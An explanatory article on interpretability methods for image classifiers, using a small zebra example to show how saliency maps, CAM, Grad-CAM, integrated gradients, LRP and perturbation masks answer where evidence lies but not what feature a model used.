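# What interpretability methods leave out: inputs, representation spaces, and the "where" and "what" of saliency maps

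## The parts of an image classifier and what an explanation can be about

Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI, aims to make machine-learning models understandable to people. Much of it concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "horse". Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings (the parameters) come from training on labelled pictures. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) counts 25 million parameters in ResNet50, a widely used network, and 632 million in the larger ViT-H. Anyone with a copy of such a network can read all of its parameters, but they would not explain why a given photograph scored highest for "zebra".

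Researchers have built several kinds of methods to close this gap. A saliency map is an image-shaped array of scores for how much each region mattered to the output. Concept methods associate properties that people can name, such as "striped", with patterns in the network's internal numbers. Prototype methods compare pieces of the image with stored pieces of training images. People call all of these results "explanations", although the results describe different parts of the classifier.

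### Encoder, feature map and head

An image classifier is two functions applied one after the other. The encoder g turns an image x into an internal representation g(x), and the head h turns that representation into scores, so the output is h(g(x)). These scores are logits, raw numbers that a last step converts into probabilities. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) splits a vision model in the same way. The letters vary between papers. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses f for the encoder, which it calls the "backbone", and g for the head.

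A deep network can be cut after any of its layers, so where to cut is partly a choice. Researchers often cut near the end, which leaves a small head. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which presents a method for explaining vision models through concepts, notes that final layers are commonly linear. In a linear layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, plus a constant.

Many encoders are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of responses. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and found edge detectors in the first layers and increasingly complex patterns in later layers. The encoder's final output is the feature map, a grid W positions wide and H positions high with C numbers at each position, one for each channel. Each position corresponds roughly to a region of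 the image.

For example, suppose the feature map for a photograph of a zebra on grass is a 2×2 grid with two channels. Channel 1 responds to stripes and has the value 4 in the top-left position and 0 in the other three. Channel 2 responds to grass and has the value 2 in both bottom positions and 0 in both top ones.

The head first pools each channel, here by averaging it over the grid. Channel 1 gives (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1 and channel 2 gives (0 + 0 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1, so the pooled vector is (1, 1). Pooling discards position, so a map with its 4 in the bottom-right corner would give the same vector. A linear layer then computes the logits. Its weights for "zebra" are 3 on stripes and 1 on grass, its weights for "horse" are −1 and 2, and it adds no constants. The zebra logit is 3·1 + 1·1 = 4 and the horse logit is −1·1 + 2·1 = 1, so the classifier's output is "zebra".

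The pooled vector is a point in a plane, and any other photograph would also give a point in that plane, which is this layer's representation space. The representation space of a trained network works the same way but has far more dimensions. Much work on concepts assumes that networks represent meaningful properties as directions in such a space, which *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* calls the linear representation hypothesis. In the zebra example, the concept vector for "striped" is (1, 0), and the strength of the concept in an image is how far the image's point lies along that direction.

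The example simplifies by stipulating that its stripes channel responds to stripes. In a trained network, somebody has to establish what a channel responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes single units that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. It adds that a network's concepts need not match anything people have a word for.

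### Four questions

With the numbers on the table, a reader could ask four different things about the zebra prediction.

- Location: where in the input does the evidence lie? Of the zebra logit of 4, the top-left position supplies 3, each bottom position supplies 0.5, and the top-right position supplies nothing.
- Content: what property does the representation hold? Stripes at the top left, grass along the bottom.
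- Combination: how do the represented properties combine into the output? The head adds 3 per unit of stripes and 1 per unit of grass for "zebra", and for "horse" it subtracts 1 per unit of stripes and adds 2 per unit of grass.
- Computation: how does the encoder compute those properties from pixels? The example contains no answer. The value 4 came out of g, and g stayed closed. An answer would trace which earlier filters feed the stripes channel, perhaps detectors for light-dark edges at certain angles, and how their outputs combine.

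Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Suppose channel 1 actually responds to any sharp contrast between black and white. Every number above, including the location scores, stays the same for this photograph. But the zebra logit would now go up for a photograph of a Dalmatian, and nobody could have predicted that from the location scores.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalizes this point. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that people use to answer a chosen set of causal questions about a system. Defining an interpretability task means choosing the questions, which kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure error. When those choices do not single out one explanation, several incompatible ones can do equally well. If the only question is how this one photograph got its score, stripes and black-and-white contrast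 are two such explanations.

Much of the literature uses two words, "where" and "what", for part of this list. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that a saliency map shows which part of an image is relevant but not what the network does with it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses "where" for the important pixels and "what" for the features a model recognised there, and proposes a method meant to identify both. Rudin's "what" is slightly broader, since it includes combination and perhaps computation as well as the content that Achtibat and colleagues mean. This ambiguity is a good reason to separate four questions instead of two.

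All four concern a model that has already been trained. A separate line of work, training-data attribution, studies why training produced this model and not another by tracing the model's behaviour to particular training examples. Barez and colleagues point out that these methods do not address the model's internal computation.

### What an explanation describes

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, borrows three useful terms. The explanandum is the thing to explain, such as a network's classification of one photograph. The explanation is the process, such as an algorithm that computes a heatmap. The explanans is the output of that process, in this case the heatmap.

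Two explanations of the same prediction can describe different objects. An explanation's target is the object it describes. A saliency map scores pixels, so its target is an input. A concept vector's target is a representation space. A list of the weights 3, 1, −1 and 2 describes the head, and a trace of the filters that build the stripes channel describes the encoder. Wan and colleagues use the word "object" in a similar sense, though they sort objects mainly by whether they cover a single image, a category or the whole model.

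Targets and questions tend to go together, but the pairing isn't strict. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can compute importance scores for internal channels as well as for pixels. Scores for channels describe a representation. In the zebra example, the stripes channel scores 3 and the grass channel scores 1.

The words "local" and "global" describe an explanation's coverage. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for example that stripes contributed 3 of the 4 points in this photograph's zebra logit. A global explanation describes what the model does or has learned in general, such as that each unit of pooled stripes adds 3 to the zebra logit in any photograph. For a linear head, a local contribution is a global weight times the strength of the property in the image, so stripes contribute 0 in a photograph without them, even though the weight is still 3. In deeper parts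 of a network, local and global explanations are not related so simply. Some explanations also fall between the two. Wan and colleagues call explanations of a whole category semi-local, and Dembinsky and colleagues place concepts in the middle because detecting a concept in one image is local, while its overall contribution to the model's behaviour is global.

Explanations also differ in whether they are added after training or built into the model. A post hoc method explains a trained model without changing it. A built-in explanation is part of the model's design, and the network produces it while computing its output. A standard example is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of human-chosen concepts and then computes the class from those predictions. Rudin reserves the word "interpretable" for models with a form that people can follow and "explainable" for black boxes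 with a second, post hoc model attached, but most authors use the words interchangeably. A model with a built-in explanation can still be partly opaque, for example when a head that anyone can check by hand sits on top of an opaque encoder.

### Faithfulness and completeness

An explanation can be easy to follow but wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people often conflate: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

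An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model works. Rudin gives the example of a criminal justice model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and doesn't explicitly use race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data sets she knows, so a second model that does use race could make nearly the same predictions. The second model would be an unfaithful explanation of the first because it would misdescribe how the first model makes its predictions.

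With images, nobody has the correct answer to compare an explanation against. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a person looking at a heatmap that highlights an odd region. The classifier may be relying on the wrong thing, or the classifier may be fine and the heatmap wrong. Looking at the heatmap does not reveal which is true. A sensible-looking heatmap is no more trustworthy, because a faulty method can produce one for a faulty model. Researchers have therefore devised many tests. Their review covers 362 publications and sorts the metrics into 41 groups, 18 of which directly measure faithfulness, which it calls "fidelity". Few of the metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good.

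An explanation is complete, as the term is used here, if its parts add up to the output they explain. The location scores for the zebra logit are complete, since 3 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, and so are the channel scores, since 3 + 1 = 4. If the head added a constant to the logit, a complete explanation would have to account for that as well. Two complete explanations of the same number can therefore answer different questions, and neither contains the other. A complete explanation can also be unfaithful. Crediting each of the four positions with 1 point would also give a sum of 4, although the top-right position contributed nothing. Some earlier reviews use the word differently and list completeness next to soundness as a component of fidelity.

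### The claim to test

The claim that most interpretability methods answer one or two of the four questions can be tested by counting the answers each method gives. An answer counts only if the explanation itself supplies it. If a viewer sees a highlighted flank and thinks of stripes, the stripes come from the viewer's general knowledge and don't count. Each answer also needs some evidence of faithfulness, or a method could score well by producing more material. A method that answered three or four questions about the same prediction and passed such tests would be a counterexample, and many counterexamples would refute the claim.

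Wan and colleagues report that research on visual recognition concentrates on the head and the features it receives. Work on the encoder, they say, is at an early stage and deals mostly with its top layers, where meaningful properties are more likely to appear. Barez and colleagues divide the field by the kind of evidence each family of methods provides. In their account, input attribution, which includes saliency maps, identifies which inputs influence an output. Concept methods show what information a representation holds, usually as a correlation unless researchers also intervene on the representation. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the steps in between as circuits, which are subgraphs of the network's computation with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. They consider its causal claims the strongest among these families, but warn that an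 analysis may find one real pathway to a behaviour and miss others.

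## What a saliency map measures

In the zebra example, the top-left position supplied 3 of the 4 points in the zebra logit. That was easy to work out because the head was linear and the calculation went back only as far as the feature map. To score pixels, a method must also go back through the encoder, where effects don't simply add up. Researchers have used several definitions of how much a pixel "mattered", so two methods can give different maps of the same prediction without either being wrong.

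### The input gradient

One definition is how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows its influence. A deep network has no such weights, but near a particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

S_c(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀

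S_c is the logit for class c. The vector w is the gradient of S_c, and each of its entries is the rate at which the logit changes as one input value changes. Computing w takes one backward pass through the network.

A colour pixel has three input values, for red, green and blue, so it has three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest magnitude. If the gradients at a pixel are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the map shows 0.5. It does not show that the 0.5 came from green, or that more green would have lowered the score.

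A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributes to it. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) point out that the gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector w, so every image gets the same map. They think a weaker form of this problem explains why the gradient maps of deep networks are diffuse, with strong responses in parts of the image that hold no obvious information. Multiplying the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel, makes the map depend on the image even for a linear classifier.

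A gradient can also be zero where the input mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a common step in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0 even though f is higher there than at x = 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, since 2 × 0 is 0.

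Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, which is the change in f. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. This total is a difference from the baseline, which someone has to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition. Then x_i − x′_i is zero for any black pixel, so the fully black parts of a zebra's stripes get a score of zero even if the network relies on them.

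Completeness doesn't single out one method either. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit for the output of 1. Shapley-Shubik, another complete method, changes the inputs one at a time, averages over every order, and gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective, but they argued that their method, integrated gradients, was the only one of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method.

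### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) avoids the encoder altogether. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks with the same ending as the zebra classifier, a pooling step followed by one linear layer. In such a network the logit is a weighted sum over channels and positions, and the order of summing doesn't matter. Summing over the channels first leaves one number at each position:

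M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(x, y)

Here f_k(x, y) is the value of channel k at position (x, y), and w_k^c is the head's weight from that channel to class c. The map's value at (x, y) is that position's contribution to the logit for class c, apart from a constant factor if the network averages over positions instead of summing.

The location scores for the zebra photograph were a class activation map. The top-left score is (3·4 + 1·0)/4 = 3, where 4 in the denominator is the number of positions. The map depends on the class. For "horse", the same feature map gives −1 at the top left, 0 at the top right and 1 at each bottom position, which adds up to the horse logit of 1. In a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

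The maps are coarse. In the modified versions of two standard networks, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, each map was a 14×14 grid, which has to be stretched to the size of the image. Stretching treats each value as if it came from the matching patch of the photograph, although the encoder may have used a wider area to compute it. Zhou and colleagues also had to replace the final layers of existing networks and retrain them, which lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases.

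Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining. Where a network has no single weight from a channel to a class, they use the average gradient of the logit with respect to that channel, and then keep only the positive part of the weighted sum:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij, and L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

A^k is channel k of the feature map, y^c is the logit for class c, and Z is the number of positions. In the zebra classifier, the average gradients for "zebra" are 0.75 for stripes and 0.25 for grass, and the map is again 3, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. For "horse", the ReLU turns the −1 at the top left into 0. The remaining scores add up to 2, but the horse logit is 1, so Grad-CAM is not complete. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because pixels with negative values probably belong to other categories, and including them makes the maps worse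 at locating objects. With a more complicated head, the average gradient is also only a linear approximation of the head.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does go through the encoder. It treats the logit as a fixed quantity of "relevance" and passes it back, layer by layer, to the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) requires the total to stay the same in every layer, a property called conservation. A pixel's value is the amount of the logit that ends up there, and a negative value is evidence against the class.

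The basic rule divides the relevance of each neuron among its inputs. A neuron here is one channel at one position. If neuron i has the value a_i and a weight w_ij to neuron j, it contributes z_ij = a_i·w_ij, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to j. Then

R(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j)·R_j

Neuron i adds up what it receives from every neuron it feeds: R_i = Σ_j R(i←j).

In one step inside the zebra encoder, the stripes neuron at the top left has the value 4 and relevance 3, and the grass neuron just below it has the value 2 and relevance 0.5. To keep the numbers small, we assume that both neurons take all their input from a single location in the layer below. That location has an edge channel with the value 2 and a green channel with the value 1.

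- The stripes neuron has weights of 2.5 on edge and −1 on green, so the contributions are 5 and −1, which sum to 4. Edge receives (5/4)·3 = 3.75 and green receives (−1/4)·3 = −0.75.
- The grass neuron has weights of 0.5 on edge and 1 on green, so the contributions are 1 and 1, which sum to 2. Each channel receives (1/2)·0.5 = 0.25.

| Channel in the layer below | From the stripes neuron | From the grass neuron | Total |
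|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 3.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Green | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Both channels | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The step conserves relevance, since 3 + 0.5 went in and 3.5 came out. LRP computed separate scores for edge and green, and for each route by which relevance arrived, but a heatmap of this layer would add them together and show only the 3.5. Achtibat and colleagues' method, which a later section covers, keeps some of these scores separate.

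Conservation alone does not determine how relevance is distributed among the inputs. Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints and say that different algorithms can satisfy them with different results. They construct a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but gives every input's relevance the same sign as the prediction, so no input counts as evidence against it. The basic rule also produces very large messages when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9, the denominator z_j is 0.1, and a relevance of 3 turns into messages of 150 and −147. A common variant, which *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies to microscope images of tissue, adds a constant to the size of the denominator. This keeps the messages small, but they no longer add up exactly to the relevance being distributed.

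Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP for a different reason. They want attributions to depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, a property they call implementation invariance. Gradients and integrated gradients have this property, but LRP does not. Two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still get different LRP maps, because the rule depends on how each network does the calculation. Whether this counts against LRP depends on what the map is meant to show. If it is meant to show location, it seems odd that two networks with the same behaviour should get different maps. But a method with implementation invariance cannot show how the encoder computes its result, since it gives the same map for two encoders that compute the same function differently.

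### Perturbation

The fourth approach changes the image and measures how the score changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image to find which ones mattered for its classification. If covering the top-left quarter of the zebra photograph removed the stripes response and changed nothing else, the zebra logit would fall from 4 to 1, a drop of 3. That agrees with the class activation map because the head is linear. In a nonlinear network, covering one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two striped flanks is enough for a full score, covering only one doesn't change the score, so both look unimportant.

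Fong and Vedaldi therefore search over whole masks. A mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 deletes it. Φ(x₀; m) is the edited image, f_c is the network's score for class c, and the best mask is

m* = argmin over m of λ·‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The first term is a penalty for each deleted pixel, weighted by λ, and the second is the score that remains after the deletion. The goal is to find a small deletion that greatly lowers the score. A low value in the mask means that the pixel belongs to such a deletion. The value is not the pixel's share of the logit, and the mask values don't have to sum to any particular total.

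The result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Fong and Vedaldi try a constant colour, random noise and blurring, and the search tends to exploit the network's quirks with all three, though less with blurring. In one case the mask added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole the network was supposed to recognise. To discourage this, Fong and Vedaldi use smooth, low-resolution masks and shift the image slightly during the search.

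This approach lets anyone check a map by making the edit. In a photograph of a truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper. But when Fong and Vedaldi perturbed a box there, the network's probability for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Perturbing a box chosen from their own mask lowered the probability substantially.

### One number for each location

All four methods produce one number at each location, however many values the representation has there. The gradient method takes the largest of the three colour gradients. CAM and Grad-CAM sum over the channels of the feature map. In Zhou and colleagues' networks, CAM replaces the 1,024 channels at each position of the last feature map with one number. An LRP heatmap sums the relevance of the channels at each point. Fong and Vedaldi's mask starts with one value per pixel, which fades all three colours together.

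In the zebra classifier, a position with 4 units of stripes and no grass gets the same "zebra" score as one with 12 units of grass and no stripes, because 3·4 = 1·12. Channels can also cancel each other out. A position with 2 units of stripes and 1 of grass scores −2 + 2 = 0 for "horse", the same as an empty position, even though it contains evidence both for and against "horse". Achtibat and colleagues describe an attribution map as a superposition of many separate processes inside the model, all working on the same parts of the input.

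### Is the map right about location?

A saliency map that doesn't show what the evidence is could still reliably show where it is in the input, but researchers have no correct map to check it against.

One common check compares the map with boxes that people have drawn around objects. On a standard localization benchmark, Selvaraju and colleagues reported error rates of 56.5% for boxes derived from Grad-CAM and 61.1% for boxes derived from gradients, with both methods applied to VGG-16. A wrong class also counts as an error. This check measures how well a map finds objects, but a network may use the background, as in one of Sundararajan and colleagues' images, where the attributions for a cabbage butterfly include the leaf. Another check removes the pixels the map ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls. But the score may fall just because the network never saw such a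 damaged image in training. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated a faulty method from a faulty model or from the side effects of editing the image, so they turned to axioms.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more modest test. If a map describes what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. The paper did this in two ways. The first was to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, which took 17 stages for the image classifier Inception v3. The second was to shuffle the labels of the training images and train a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so nothing it learned connects the images with their correct labels.

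Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM clearly failed, because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its output by the Grad-CAM map. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation map did change visibly, but it still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues compare these methods to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using any model. Its output looks much like many saliency maps. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backpropagation seems to partly reconstruct the input.

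After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph in the integrated gradients map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores almost at once, so pixels that had counted for the class were now about as likely to count against it as for it. Much of this follows from the formula, which multiplies a gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. That difference stays the same when the weights change. Where the input equals the baseline, as in the empty background of a handwritten digit, the score is zero for any network.

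The test covered neither LRP nor Fong and Vedaldi's masks. Adebayo and colleagues note that one version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in networks that use only ReLUs and have no added constants, so the two methods should behave similarly in those networks.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) disputes the use of this output-first procedure for evaluating explanations. The result depends partly on how one measures similarity. In the original experiments, by a measure called structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. It also isn't obvious how much a good map should change, because, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge, a network's architecture alone produces a representation with some useful structure, even when the weights are random. And a method could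 easily pass without ever producing a correct map, for example by generating random noise from the network's weights. Failing the test is therefore fairly strong evidence against using a method to debug a model, but passing it is weak evidence in favour. Adebayo and colleagues presented the test as a first check, not a verdict on existing methods.

A stronger test requires knowing which pixels a network's decision depends on. In 2023, Casper and colleagues arranged this by training networks to change their decision when a small pattern, called a trigger, was inserted into an image. They then ran 16 attribution methods from the Captum software library and measured the average difference between each map and a correct mask with 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all except Zeiler and Fergus's method of covering parts of the image almost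 always did worse than a blank map of zeros.

The measure heavily penalizes maps that spread small scores widely. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the trigger covers 4. A blank map is wrong by 1 on each trigger pixel, for a total error of 4. A map with 1 on every trigger pixel and 0.1 on the other 96 has a total error of 9.6, although anyone looking at it would spot the trigger. A map that marks only one trigger pixel has an error of 3, which is lower than the blank map's. The result shows that most of these methods do not isolate the responsible pixels, but user studies would be needed to tell whether a person could find the trigger with their help.

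These findings are from 2018 to 2023, and those on randomization come from networks that are now old. They are stronger evidence about particular formulas, such as the effect of multiplying by the input, than about how well maps work on current models. Researchers still have no agreed test for the latter. Wan and colleagues (2025) list the lack of unified evaluation metrics among the problems that recent surveys agree on, so a recent paper's claim to have more faithful maps depends on which metric it used.

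## Why a saliency map does not show which feature was used

Suppose a saliency map is right about location, meaning it highlights exactly the regions that raised the score. Rudin argues that a map can still leave out so much that it makes no sense as an explanation, even when the classifier's prediction is also correct.

### Rudin's husky

Rudin argues that a saliency map doesn't show what the network does with the highlighted part of an image. Her example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two saliency maps, one showing the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other showing the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. If the first explains why the image might contain a husky, the second explains equally well why it might contain a flute. Rudin grants that maps are useful for finding out which parts of an image a classifier ignores.

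She also objects to publishing maps only for the correct class. A map that highlights the dog seems to justify the label "husky", but the map for "flute" can look much the same. Because saliency maps tend to follow edges, she expects maps for different classes to be similar quite often. They could be identical even for a network that is always wrong.

Rudin's figure is a single image, but others have reported the same thing. *MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) applied several methods to a photograph of a wolf, which the network classified correctly, with "fox" ranked second. The maps for "wolf" and "fox" showed no significant difference, and most covered nearly the whole animal. Kumar and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had a reason to pick a striking case. Maps for different classes can also differ, as the "dome" and "palace" maps of one building did.

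When the maps for two classes look alike, the method may be insensitive to the class, and a better method could fix that. But the maps may also be accurate, because the same region counts towards both classes. The region may even count far more towards one class without the viewer noticing. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) points out that people read heatmaps by their relative values. If software stretches every map over the full range of colours, a dog's face that scores 3 in one map and 0.03 in another will look the same in both.

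### The argument in steps

The husky figure illustrates Rudin's conclusion but doesn't prove it, since a critic could blame the particular method. Her argument can be restated with three premises that don't depend on one:

1. A saliency map gives one score to each location.
2. A location usually has several properties at once, such as a colour, a texture and a shape.
3. Two models can use different properties of the same location and still give that location the same score.

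If all three are true, a viewer who has only the map cannot tell which of the two models produced it.

The methods in the previous section all satisfy the first premise. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate the second with a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The attribution map highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether the network used the colour of these parts, their shape, or both.

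The third premise needs a proof, and two very small models are enough.

### Two models with the same map

Two hypothetical models, A and B, share an encoder that produces a 2×2 feature map with two channels, "red" and "striped". For a photograph with a red striped scarf in the top-left corner, both channels might be 1 at the top-left position and 0 everywhere else. Both models average each channel over the four positions, which gives the pooled vector (0.25, 0.25). Model A's head has a weight of 2 on red and 0 on striped, and model B's head reverses these weights.

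- Model A's logit is 2·0.25 + 0·0.25 = 0.5.
- Model B's logit is 0·0.25 + 2·0.25 = 0.5.

In both class activation maps, the top-left position scores 2·1/4 = 0.5 and the other three score 0. Grad-CAM gives the same result. Covering the scarf doesn't distinguish the models either, because it sets both channels to 0 and lowers both logits from 0.5 to 0.

If we repaint the scarf grey but keep its stripes, "red" falls to 0 and "striped" stays at 1. Model A's logit then falls to 0, while model B's stays at 0.5. The two models had the same prediction and the same map for the original photograph, so no one could have told from that map which model's prediction would change.

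More generally, changing the head's weights by a vector d leaves the class activation map of a given photograph the same as long as d·f = 0 at every position, where f is the list of channel values at that position. In the example, going from model A to model B changes the weights by (−2, 2). At the top left, both channel values are 1, so d·f = (−2)·1 + 2·1 = 0.

Real feature maps leave the head's weights much more freedom. One of the networks that Zhou and colleagues used for class activation mapping has 1,024 channels and a 14×14 grid, so keeping a photograph's map fixed imposes 196 equations on 1,024 weights. The weights could therefore change in at least 828 independent directions without altering the map or the logit. Most of the resulting heads would classify other images poorly. The calculation proves that many different heads could produce the same map, not that trained networks often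 differ in this way.

The proof is exact for maps computed at the feature map and for covering a whole region. Maps traced back to the pixels can differ between the two models. If the encoder detects stripes by comparing neighbouring pixels, model B's gradient will be strongest along the edges of the stripes, while model A's may spread over the whole scarf. This difference could give an expert a hint, but an unreliable one, because a map may follow edges whatever the network computes, and a detector for red may also respond most strongly where the red area ends.

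A trained network in Achtibat and colleagues' paper seems to do something similar. It estimates people's ages from photographs, and its attribution maps for three faces all focus on the region around the eyes. According to their method, which separates the contributions of different channels, the network put one face in the 3–7 age group because of its large irises and round eyes; another in the 25–32 group because of the visible white of the eye and the more apparent eyebrows; and the third in the over-60 group because of heavy wrinkles, pronounced tear sacs and a large knobby nose. The photographs and the classes both differ, so this comparison is less controlled than the scarf example. The evidence also depends on whether their method is right and on the names they chose for what the channels detect.

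### Three meanings of "what"

The "what" that a saliency map leaves out can mean at least three things.

The "what" of a saliency map can mean the object in the highlighted region, in this case a scarf. The viewer identifies the scarf from the photograph, and it would be a scarf even if no network had processed the image. Viewers can easily overrate a map because they recognise the object and assume that the network did too. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks (2020)*, a user study, also warns that a map may lead people to neglect important attributes that it doesn't highlight.

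"What" can also refer to content, the property that the encoder represents at that location, such as red or striped. Looking at the photograph doesn't show which property that is.

Finally, it can mean how the rest of the network uses the property, which is the question of combination. Models A and B represent exactly the same properties and differ only in how they use them, so a complete and correct list of everything the encoder represents would not tell them apart. The property can also differ while its use stays the same, as would happen if the zebra classifier's stripes channel actually responded to any black-and-white contrast.

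Papers that promise to supply the missing "what" often use the word with different meanings. Tan and colleagues want an explanation of the form "this area looks like a Scott Oriole's head". Such an explanation names a part of the bird, which is close to the first meaning, but it does not show whether the colour or the shape of the head makes the area look that way.

*Concept Visualization* (Giulivi and Boracchi, 2024) maps where an image resembles a concept, but doesn't show whether a classifier used that resemblance. The method uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images so that pictures and texts with similar content get similar vectors. Suppose someone builds a classifier for cats and dogs by adding a head on top of CLIP, and shows it a tiger. It will probably answer "cat". By comparing patches of the photograph with dictionary definitions, the method can map where the image resembles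 the concept "feline". Giulivi and Boracchi suggest that this map explains the answer. But the method doesn't use the classifier's head, so the map would be the same if the head had relied on the tiger's fur colour. The map shows that CLIP's representation of that region is related to "feline", which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### Which question a map answers

Part of the problem in the husky example may be that nobody specified what the saliency map was supposed to explain. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that saliency maps have no agreed purpose and sorts the questions a map could answer along two axes.

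One axis is the reference frame. A pointwise question, such as "Why husky?", is about the evidence for one class. A contrastive question, such as "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?", is about whatever favours one class over another. The other axis is granularity, which runs from a single class ("Why husky?") to a group of classes ("Why dog?"). The axes can be combined, as in "Why husky and not other dogs?" or "Why car and not truck?"

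For the zebra photograph, a simple way to answer "Why zebra and not horse?" is to subtract the "horse" map (−1, 0, 1, 1) from the "zebra" map (3, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which gives 4, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. These values add up to 3, the difference between the two logits. The pointwise map and the contrastive map are both correct, but the grass counts in favour of "zebra" in the first, which explains the "zebra" logit alone, and against it in the second, which explains the difference.

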